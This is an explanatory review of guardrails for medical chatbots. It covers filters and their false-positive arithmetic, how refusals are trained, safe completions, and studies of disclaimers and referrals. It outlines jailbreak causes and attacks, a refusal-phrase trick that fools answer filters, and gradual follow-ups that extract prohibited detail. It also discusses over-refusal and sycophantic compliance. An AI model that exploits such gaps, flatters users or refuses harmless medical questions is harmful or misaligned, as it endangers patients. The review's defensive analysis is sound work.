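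GPT-5.3 had the lowest unsafe response rate, at 0.2%. The rate was 4.1% for the newer GPT-5.5, 7.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8.7% for Grok-4.3. Rates varied widely by subject. Grok gave unsafe answers to 75.5% of the queries on chemical and biological weapons, and these answers, about 83 in all, made up most of its failures in the test. The team reached the models through programming interfaces, so the public apps, which have their own instructions and filters, may behave differently.

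Three of the seven medical models gave unsafe answers to more than 60% of the queries. They were made by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries. After a medical fine-tune called UltraMedical, that rate was 61.2%, and the rate of step-by-step help rose from 1.5% to 47.5%.

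Li and colleagues attribute the change to medical training data without explicit safety constraints. Another medical fine-tune of the same model reached only 4.8%, so medical training doesn't necessarily undo a learned refusal.

A language model graded all the answers. It was GPT-5 according to the main text but the smaller GPT-5-mini according to the appendix. On 200 queries that people had also graded, its judgment of whether an answer was unsafe matched theirs 91% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 1.6% from one of 61.2%, but not to rank the safest models, because GPT-5.3's rate of 0.2% amounts to about two answers. The grading model also comes from the same company as the two GPT models and may apply the same standard of safety.

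Li and colleagues then tested how well four filters screened requests, using the harmful queries and 1,000 harmless questions from American medical licensing exams. They also put three of the filters in front of several models and measured how often an unsafe answer still got through.

| Filter | Harmful queries blocked | Harmless questions blocked | Unsafe answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1.6% unfiltered) | Unsafe answers, OpenBioLLM-8B (61.8% unfiltered) |
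|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 98.6% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 3.8% | not reported | not reported |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 34.0% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The appendix gives lower false positive rates for three filters: 6.4% for Llama Guard, 1.3% for ShieldGemma and 0.1% for OpenAI's service. The raw counts for ShieldGemma and Granite imply that they blocked about 95% and 97% of the harmful queries, slightly less than the percentages in the table. The test covers each filter at only one setting, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's service is worse at recognising medical harm or just has a higher threshold.

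The last two columns show that a filter's detection rate can be a poor guide to how much protection it adds. OpenAI's service blocked almost half of the harmful queries and nearly halved the unsafe answers from OpenBioLLM, a medical model that rarely refuses. But it made no measurable difference to Llama, and it reduced the rate of unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another general model, only from 20.7% to 18.5%. If the filter's misses had been unrelated to the model's, that rate would have fallen to about 11%. The service seems to have caught mainly the queries that these two general models would have refused anyway. Operators therefore can't estimate the protection from two layers by multiplying their failure rates.

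Llama Guard stopped nearly all unsafe answers by blocking queries and returning a standard refusal. The judge also scored "safe helpfulness", meaning whether an answer leaves out the harmful details and still offers sound guidance, such as where to get medical help. Llama scored 96.2% on its own but only 1.3% with Llama Guard in front, because the standard refusals scored zero. The remaining 1.3% matches what Llama would have earned on the 1.4% of queries that the filter missed.

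This is a serious problem when the person asking is suicidal or has already taken an overdose, but the stock message causes it more than the blocking does. An operator could write a separate message for each type of risk, or have a fallback model reply without the dangerous details.

### How many of the blocks are correct

MEDHARM tested roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless queries. In a real service, nearly all questions are harmless, and this changes what a false positive rate means in practice. Let π be the share of queries that are harmful, d the share of those that the filter catches, and f its false positive rate. The share of blocks that are correct is

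πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If 1 query in 1,000 is harmful, a million queries include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. The true share varies between services, and few operators publish it.

| Per million queries | Llama-Guard-3-1B | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries blocked | 986 | 460 |
| Harmful queries missed | 14 | 540 |
| Harmless queries blocked | 73,926 | 1,998 |
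| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.3% | 19% |

Llama Guard would block about 75 people for every one whose query was harmful. OpenAI's service is much more likely to be correct when it blocks a query, but it misses more than half of the harmful ones. Which is worse depends on the harm a missed query can do and on what happens to the people whose harmless questions go unanswered.

The 19% is a rough figure because it rests on two wrongly blocked exam questions out of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, which would put the share of blocks that are correct between roughly 6% and 66%. Llama Guard's 1.3% is more stable, and would be about 1.5% with the appendix's lower false positive rate.

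Exam questions are also an imperfect stand-in for what patients write. They tend to be long, formal descriptions of cases, while a worried parent might type six words with no context. Li and colleagues describe one of the harmless clinical questions that Llama Guard blocked, which was about relieving breathing distress in dying patients. Relatives caring for a dying person at home could well ask the same thing.

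The proportion of blocks that are correct depends as much on the share of harmful queries as on the quality of the filter. On a service where people often discuss drug use, 1 query in 100 might be harmful. At that rate, about 12% of Llama Guard's blocks would be correct, compared with about 70% of blocks by OpenAI's service.

The same arithmetic shows why developers use two stages. Suppose Llama Guard only flagged queries, and a slower second check then blocked 95% of the flagged harmful queries and 2% of the flagged harmless ones. The system would still stop about 937 of the 1,000 harmful queries but would wrongly block only about 1,480 harmless ones, so 39% of its blocks would be correct. The second check would examine about 75,000 queries instead of a million. The second check's rates are invented, and a real one might do worse because the harmless queries that reach it already look suspicious.

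### Why filters make mistakes

A filter can make mistakes when the text it judges differs from the text it was trained on. This happens in many chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents before answering. For example, a health chatbot might add passages from a medicine leaflet to the user's question, and the filter may then receive both.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages added to each. The passages don't change what the user is asking for, so a reliable filter should give the same verdict both times. On average, the filters changed their verdict on 10.9% of requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The worst filter changed its verdict on 24%.

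When the filters judged answers, they changed their verdict in 8.4% of cases. One of the five models ranked second for stability on requests but last on answers, so operators need to test a filter on whichever of the two they plan to screen.

Adding a single passage was enough to cause most of the trouble, and asking the filters to reason for longer helped only a little. A simpler fix for request checks may be to show the filter the user's question without the passages. Answer checks are harder to fix because the filter may need the leaflet to tell whether the answer is right.

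Filters can also learn misleading patterns from their training examples. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two collections of answers that developers use to train filters. In one, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests had the label "harmless". Refusals usually are harmless, but a filter trained on these examples may learn that any answer that sounds like a refusal is safe, whatever else it contains.

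To test this, the team added short refusal phrases to harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. For 37.7% of the harmful answers, at least one of three such phrases caused WildGuard, a filter trained on that collection, to change its label to harmless. Neutral sentences in the same place did so for only 0.7%. Two filters whose training data included more varied safe answers, such as offers of other help, had rates of about 5%, close to their rates for neutral sentences. Smaller filters were generally more vulnerable than larger ones in the same family.

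Ordinary users can run into this problem without trying to. Models sometimes begin by declining and then supply much of what the user asked for, a pattern that the human reviewers for MEDHARM specifically looked for. An answer filter should catch such half-refusals, but they are the kind of text that may mislead it. Feng and colleagues reduced the average failure rate of seven filters from 16.4% to 3.4% by suppressing a small number of their internal components, without retraining.

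Finally, requests change after a filter is released. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar form from a new kind of harm in ordinary language. Misinformation is an example of the second, since a false claim can read like any other plain text.

When staff at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, updated its filter by hand, each new threat took them 40 to 90 hours, and they could handle only three or four a month. Since April 2026, an automated system has generated new training examples and retrained the filter, which takes 16 to 24 hours per threat and about 2 hours of human work. In two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. These are the company's own figures for its own product, and the times are measured from when someone has confirmed the threat.

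Finding the threat is harder. Sangfor's system measures how far each conversation is from the most similar examples in the training data and sets aside those that are unusually far away. It then groups similar ones and sends a group to human reviewers once it has at least 30 conversations. This reduces the number of odd but harmless messages that reviewers have to read, but the first 29 people to ask a new kind of harmful question may get an answer before anyone looks into it, unless a customer or one of the company's testers reports the problem sooner.

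## Refusals learned in training

If no filter stops a message, the model may still decline to answer it. Learned refusals can cover subjects that no filter covers. They also remain when someone downloads the model and runs it without other guardrails.

### How a model learns to decline

After its initial training, a model continues whatever text it is given. It might follow a question about poisons with an answer, a page of a crime novel or a list of similar questions. Developers change this with further training, usually in two stages.

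In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations that contain the answers the developer wants, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that the first stage needs complete demonstrations and gives the model a starting tendency, while the second needs only harmful requests and a way to reinforce safe behaviour.

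The scores can come from preference training. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If a refusal scores two points more than a harmful answer, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the refusal about 88% of the time. But a single score combines everything the raters liked, including tone, accuracy and caution, so it's hard to tell how much safety contributed to it.

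Written policies make the standard more explicit. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model judges answers against a list of written principles, which reduces the need for human ratings. OpenAI used a related method, deliberative alignment, for its o1 and o3 models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how it works. The developers attach the relevant policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. A second model, also given the policy, discards unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the request and train on the remaining reasoning and answers, so the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

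### Nothing outside the model enforces a refusal

A learned refusal has the effect of a hard guardrail, but the model generates it like any other text. Training only makes a refusal more likely after certain requests, and no separate program checks that the model refuses, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

Developers measure refusals as rates. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it noted that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test, so it introduced a harder one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its surrounding safeguards, stayed within policy on the harder test in 94.5% of self-harm cases, 93.4% of violent wrongdoing cases and 98.7% of non-violent wrongdoing cases. OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary use.

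OpenAI estimated how much rarer policy violations would be with the new model by having it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and grading the results automatically. It forecast that about 20 in every 100,000 replies would break its mental health policy. Most of those replies have nothing to do with mental health, however, so the figure doesn't show how often a person in distress gets a bad answer.

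A new version of a model can also be worse at refusing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that, on the same kind of test, the score for sexual content fell from 85.7% for the previous Instant model to 80.6%, and the score for gore fell from 86.7% to 70.3%. Both drops were statistically significant. For sexual content, OpenAI relies on a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic material from users.

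Some written policies contain rules with no exceptions. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model should decline whenever a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information is general and the policy would otherwise allow it. OpenAI also trains GPT-6 Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18. Applying these rules depends on the model recognising the intent and the system estimating the user's age. OpenAI tests Astra's behaviour with minors on difficult conversations and reports that it scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. Such scores can improve because training doesn't guarantee that a model follows a rule, whereas a program enforces a password requirement every time.

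An absolute rule in a policy is good evidence of what the developer wants and what its graders penalise, but only tests can show how often the model breaks the rule.

### Two causes of failure

The usual explanation of why learned refusals fail comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and some requests bring these aims into conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model learns language from far more varied text than its safety training contains, so it can understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

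Wei and colleagues used each cause to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. One attack added style instructions that made a refusal awkward to phrase. When the team reversed those instructions, GPT-4 gave no prohibited content in response to any of the requests, which suggests that the conflict between instructions and safety mattered, not just the extra text. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these success rates describe only older models.

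The explanation is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both causes and lists claims of an educational or research purpose under competing objectives. An ordinary user's mention that a question is for school strengthens the case for helping, but it might also work because the safety training included few requests that mentioned school. The two causes are hard to tell apart from the outside, though they call for different remedies. More varied training examples would improve coverage, while competing objectives require a change in what the training rewards.

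Wallace and colleagues write that current training uses small collections of attacks, so models quickly overfit, learning to resist those attacks while remaining vulnerable to others. OpenAI now trains a separate model to find new attacks and has used versions of it in training every production model since GPT-5.2. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that in its tests of attacks meant to get past cybersecurity refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

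OpenAI credits this large improvement to new training techniques, which is consistent with Wei and colleagues' argument that making models larger would not be enough. But the improvement was measured on expert attacks in one field, not on plain questions from patients.

Refusals can also fail when developers put a model to a new use. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) finds that refusals learned in text don't always carry over when a model controls a robot. The samples were small and each task had only one wording, so this is early evidence. Further training can also remove refusals, as it did in one of the medical fine-tunes that Li and colleagues tested.

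Models trained to refuse harmful requests can also learn to refuse harmless ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes this problem and proposes training a model to consider the unsafe reading of an ambiguous request without letting that reading determine the answer. This is a sensible goal for medicine, where many questions are ambiguous.

### Medical requests that the models had the knowledge to reject

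A model can put helpfulness ahead of its other aims even when a request isn't an attack. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write something false that they had the knowledge to recognise as false. The team chose 50 drugs, from very common to rare, each with one brand name and one generic name. In earlier work, the same models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly.

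For each drug, the team told the model that the brand-name version had new side effects and asked for a letter persuading people to take the generic version instead. Both names refer to the same drug, so the letter would make no sense. A patient could make a similar mistake, for example by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol.

The team then added two instructions to the request. One explicitly allowed the model to reject the request, and the other told it to recall the relevant drug names first.

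| Model | Complied with the plain request | Rejected the request with both instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 62% |
| Llama3-8B | 94% | 66%, without explaining the flaw |
| Llama3-70B | 58% | 92% |

Permission to reject on its own raised the rejection rate from zero to 62% for GPT-4o and 64% for GPT-4, but made little difference to the Llama models. It gave the GPT models no new information about the drugs, so the increase is good evidence for competing objectives. Their training had apparently favoured doing the task over questioning it. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes this tendency to agree with users, called sycophancy, as a possible result of taking helpfulness to an extreme, because a model that treats the user as right seems more helpful.

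An operator could put both instructions in a system prompt, but the reminder about drug names helps only with mistakes about drug names. Chen and colleagues point out that someone would have to foresee which fact the model needs for each kind of illogical request.

Fine-tuning carried over to new subjects better. The team trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 illogical drug requests paired with good rejections, which larger models had written using both instructions. It then tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples. GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama3-8B's from 30% to 99%. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79 cases and Llama3-8B in 70, so some of the correct rejections didn't show that the model had found the flaw. The team saw similar improvements with writers' pen names, performers and places.

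The fine-tuned models also refused some valid requests. Chen and colleagues wrote 20 such requests, half of them based on real drug safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini refused 5 and Llama3-8B refused 8. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning did not lead to over-rejection, because the models mostly complied and explained their refusals. That seems too generous. With only 20 requests, the true refusal rate could plausibly be 9% to 49% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% to 64% for Llama3-8B. Even rates of 9% and 19% would be a nuisance in a service that sends out recall notices.

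The five models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates don't describe current chatbots. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.5 Instant makes significantly fewer factual errors than its predecessor on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. But the older models could already identify the drugs as the same, so better factual accuracy may not stop a model from complying. The false letter was also fairly harmless, since a patient who followed it would take the same drug under another name.

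### From refusals to safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compare two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. The o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. A user could therefore get the same dangerous information by changing the tone of the request.

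OpenAI's alternative, introduced with GPT-5, is to judge the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general "safe completion" without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Under the policy on wrongdoing, the test is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A question about how car thieves work can get a broad overview of well-known methods, but no instructions.

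During reinforcement learning, one grader gives each answer a safety score s and another gives it a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product,

r = h × s.

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The scores in this example are invented:

| Answer to the question about car thieves | Safety s | Helpfulness h | Reward r |
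|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General overview with advice on protecting a car | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

A bare refusal receives little reward, so training encourages the model to add something useful. The third row shows a weakness in the formula. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but because the formula multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, a small violation can increase the reward if it makes the answer much more helpful. Whether this happens in practice depends on how sharply the safety grader marks down borderline answers. Helpfulness can never raise the reward only when the safety score is zero.

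The team measured the effect by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It also compared GPT-5 with o3. That comparison is more realistic but less informative about the cause, because the two models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on requests with unclear intent and left it about the same on harmless and openly malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers also tended to be milder. On a separate set of 620 requests related to biological risk, automatic graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

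In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety information scores 2, a partial answer or a concrete alternative scores 3, and a full answer scores 4. A model that adds a suggestion to every refusal will therefore score higher, even if the user isn't interested in the suggestion.

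The human ratings are more convincing on this point. Reviewers compared pairs of answers to 2,000 requests without knowing which model had written them or what OpenAI's policy was. In the controlled comparison, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. So the main benefit was more helpful answers at roughly the same level of safety.

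OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models. It published separate results for illegal activity, erotic content, hate and private information, but not for self-harm or bad medical advice. The method may work for those too, but even general information about them can be harmful. A broad overview of a dangerous diet could encourage someone with an eating disorder even if it contains no instructions.

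### Hard and soft in the same answer

A safe completion, such as a reply about a drug that omits the dose, is a hard guardrail for the omitted details and may be a soft one for the rest. The model decides what to omit each time it answers, so an operator can't classify this guardrail as hard or soft once and for all, as it could with a filter that always blocks.

This also creates a new way to fail, because someone who gets a general answer can repeatedly ask for a little more detail, and the answers may together contain something the policy would have prohibited in a single reply. Yuan and colleagues describe attackers who move from general discussion to specifics in this way, but a curious user might do the same by asking follow-up questions.

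*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives, but its own method preserves the model's decision to refuse and changes only how the refusal reads. The user gets a reason and a constructive suggestion, but no answer to the prohibited request. This method is easier to test than safe completions, but it gives up the partial answers that make them useful.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards show how standard safe completions have become at the company. The GPT-5.6 card, from July, reports results under "disallowed content" and calls its measure "not_unsafe". The Astra card, from September, puts the equivalent tests under "safe completions" and reports a "safe completion rate". The renamed measure still checks whether the model's response broke the policy, and now also covers the model's actions. A bare refusal, a careful partial answer and a full but harmless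 answer all count as successes, so the rate doesn't measure how much content the model withheld.

OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer unnecessary or judgmental caveats. SecureBio found that Astra refused more harmless biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but SecureBio tested Astra with its filters, and OpenAI tested the model without them. The two results could both be right if the model now refuses less often and its filters have become stricter.

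Trained refusals can differ between users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's training lets the company make the model refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, including requests on a wider range of subjects with both harmless and harmful uses. One user might therefore get a general answer to a question that Astra refuses to answer for another.

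## Disclaimers, referrals and other guardrails that discourage

If neither a filter nor a refusal stops an answer, the remaining guardrails can only try to influence the reader. To work, a soft guardrail has to appear when the answer is risky, and the user has to notice it and act differently because of it. Most studies look at only one of these steps, and a chatbot can do very well on the first without making anyone safer.

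### How soft guardrails reach the screen

The model itself writes some soft guardrails, such as disclaimers and referrals. A disclaimer describes the chatbot's limits, as in "I'm not a doctor", while a referral directs the user to someone else, such as a pharmacist or an emergency department. Ordinary software around the model produces most other soft guardrails.

| Measure | What produces it | When it appears |
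|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer or referral in the answer | The model, as part of its text | When training or instructions have made it likely |
| Attached warning | The interface, which adds fixed text | Always, or when a rule or classifier flags the subject |
| Crisis-line message | The model, or the interface after a classifier fires | When a message suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm |
| Break reminder | A timer or message counter in the interface | After a set amount of use |
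| Request for confirmation | The interface, as an extra click, or the model, as a question | Before the system shows or does something |
| Operator's instruction to warn or refer | The operator writes it in the system prompt, and the model carries it out | Whenever the model follows the instruction |

A timer goes off after an hour whether the user has been asking about chest pain or a recipe. A model can fit its advice to the question, but it can also leave the advice out.

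Instructions in the prompt can change how often a model adds such advice. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* compared three prompting styles for questions about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames the blood vessels. Under one style, GPT-4o included a disclaimer or a suggestion to consult a professional in 1.3% of its answers, Claude 3.5 in 6.7% and Gemini 1.5 in 20%. Under another, all three did so in around 70%. These models date from 2024, so the rates are outdated, but an operator who rewrites a system prompt today could still accidentally remove most of the warnings.

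A company can also change its chatbot's behaviour from one week to the next. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that chatbots' refusals to recommend a remedy clustered by date and by product. It concluded that medical disclaimers had more to do with changes to the chatbots than with the complaints users described.

All these measures are designed to protect the user, but with health disinformation the people who need protecting are often those the user shares it with. *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models* found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 occasionally added a note to disinformation they had written, labelling it as false. Both models are long out of date, but a better note from a newer model would not fix the problem, because someone who wants to post a false claim can delete the note before others read it.

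### Referrals in answers to patients' questions

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, tested whether models refer people more firmly when the problem is more urgent. They used 227 questions that patients had sent to online medical services about undiagnosed symptoms. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 questions as low urgency, meaning online advice would be enough at first. They rated 110 as intermediate, calling for an ordinary appointment, and 40 as high, calling for timely or urgent care in person.

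In July 2025, the team put every question to four models through their APIs, with only "You are a helpful assistant" as the system prompt. It then graded each answer by the strongest advice it contained. The five grades were no disclaimer or referral, a general disclaimer, advice to see a professional if the symptoms continue or get worse, plain advice to see one, and advice to see one urgently.

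| Model | Plain or urgent referral | Urgent referrals, out of 227 answers | Urgent referrals for low-urgency questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 87 | 9 |
| Grok 3 | 89% | 52 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 51 | 2 |

Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms continued. All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent questions. Only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions failed to tell the user plainly to see a professional.

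However, they referred many people who probably didn't need a doctor. The published counts imply that at least 177 of the 308 answers to low-urgency questions (57%) contained a plain or urgent referral, so a user who reads "see a doctor" learns little about how serious the problem is. An urgent referral is more informative, since only 15 of the 213 urgent referrals were in answers to low-urgency questions. But GPT-4o gave so few that at most 21 of its 40 high-urgency users would have received one. Some of the other high-urgency users may not have needed one, because that category included cases that could wait a little.

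Reis and colleagues didn't check whether the medical advice was correct or where in the answer the referral appeared. Grok's answers averaged 785 words, so a worried reader could easily miss a one-sentence referral. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, though its grades agreed moderately to substantially with those of two doctors.

### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) report a seemingly opposite result in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. Between February and April 2025, they asked models released from 2022 onwards 500 common medical questions, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

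The two studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, and deliberately excluded suggestions to consult a doctor. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in their test, yet it told the user to see a professional in 89% of its answers in the other study. So models seem to have largely stopped describing their own limits while still referring people to professionals. The questions also differed, since only the 2025 study included test results and drug interactions.

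Losing the disclaimer matters less if the referral remains, at least for someone with a new symptom. But a referral does not replace a disclaimer, because "See your doctor if this continues" can sound like part of good medical advice and gives the reader no reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

The yearly figures also make the downward trend look smoother than it is. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%, and Gemini alone accounts for most of that year's average. The decline is still fairly clear, because none of the four models from 2025 exceeded 2.1%.

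For medical images, the paper reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs, and a simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

Disclaimers were also rare on topics where a mistake could do harm quickly. Across all the models, they appeared in 2.5% of answers about medication and 4.8% of those about emergencies. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication.

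Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why disclaimers declined, because companies don't publish enough about how they build their models. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies drop disclaimers to win trust and increase use. That is plausible, but a company may also see the caveats as clutter. OpenAI says that one improvement in GPT-6 Astra is that it gives fewer unnecessary caveats.

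Other studies have found much higher rates. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on questions about low back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images. Several leading models nearly always included one for text questions but never for questions with images.

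In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays. For mammograms, Sharma's team had found rates from zero to 11.7%, depending on the version of GPT-4o. Both studies counted explicit statements about the model's limits, so a difference in definitions probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The type of image, the wording of the question and how researchers accessed the model may all matter. An operator can't assume that a published disclaimer rate applies to its own product.

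### Do disclaimers mark the dangerous answers?

A warning is most useful if it appears more often with bad answers than with good ones. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, tested this with ten short descriptions of eye problems, written as a patient might write them. They entered each description into the free version of each chatbot five times, in separate chats, and judged whether the advice could cause harm.

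They rated 50% of ChatGPT-4o's answers and 38% of DeepSeek R1's as potentially harmful. DeepSeek said that it couldn't give a diagnosis, or something similar, in 58% of its answers, compared with 41% for ChatGPT-4o. But its disclaimers had almost nothing to do with the danger, as four of the ten problems show:

| Problem described to DeepSeek R1 | Answers with a disclaimer | Potentially harmful answers |
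|---|---|---|
| Stye | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Dry eye | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Sudden double vision | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Damaged cornea | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Across the ten problems, the published counts give a correlation of about −0.07 between the share of answers with a disclaimer and the share that were potentially harmful. For ChatGPT-4o it is about −0.5, so disclaimers tended to be less common on problems with more potentially harmful answers. With only ten problems, neither figure is clearly different from zero. The researchers also judged harm themselves, without a fixed answer key for most of what the chatbots wrote.

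These results are consistent with the finding that referrals became stronger with urgency. A model can detect signs of a serious illness in the question and still get the answer wrong. If it treats a dangerous symptom as harmless, that mistake will probably also lead it to leave out the warning. Similarly, the highlighting in Hakim's drug-safety system missed errors that the model made with confidence.

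### Do disclaimers change what people plan to do?

A warning had a clear effect in a 2020 experiment reported in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021). In the experiment, 32 people read medication questions aloud to four simulated voice assistants, which a researcher controlled behind the scenes. Every answer contained advice that would be harmful if followed. After half of the answers, the assistant added that its information was no substitute for a doctor's advice.

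Participants then described in their own words what they would do. They said they would contact a doctor or another health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with a disclaimer (30%), compared with 4 of the 64 without one (6%). Yet in 42% of all trials they would still have followed the harmful advice. The paper links the disclaimer only to the increase in contacting a professional. Some of those people might otherwise have looked for more information rather than following the advice, so the reduction in harm could be smaller than that increase suggests.

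The assistants also repeated each question back before answering, correctly or in garbled form. This is close to a request for confirmation, except that the user didn't have to reply. Participants would have followed the advice in 33 trials after a correct repetition and in 21 after a garbled one. Repeating the question can expose a misunderstanding, but a correct repetition can also make bad advice more convincing.

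*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found a much weaker pattern. The study showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and fever in a child. The answers varied in accuracy, in how confident they sounded and in whether they had a disclaimer. People trusted inaccurate answers less, by about two points on a seven-point scale, but in 23% of cases they still agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate. Tone made little difference, and people generally found even tentative answers confident.

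Disclaimers were only modestly and inconsistently associated with willingness to seek a second opinion. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Bickmore and colleagues | Denecke and Gabarron |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Always harmful | 10 accurate answers, 5 inaccurate |
| Disclaimer | One fixed sentence, spoken right after the advice | Written by an AI tool, with varying wording and strength |
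| Design | Everyone met all four combinations of repetition and disclaimer, in random order | Everyone saw the same exchanges in a fixed order, without all combinations |
| Outcome | An open question about what the person would do | Agreement with a statement about seeking a second opinion |
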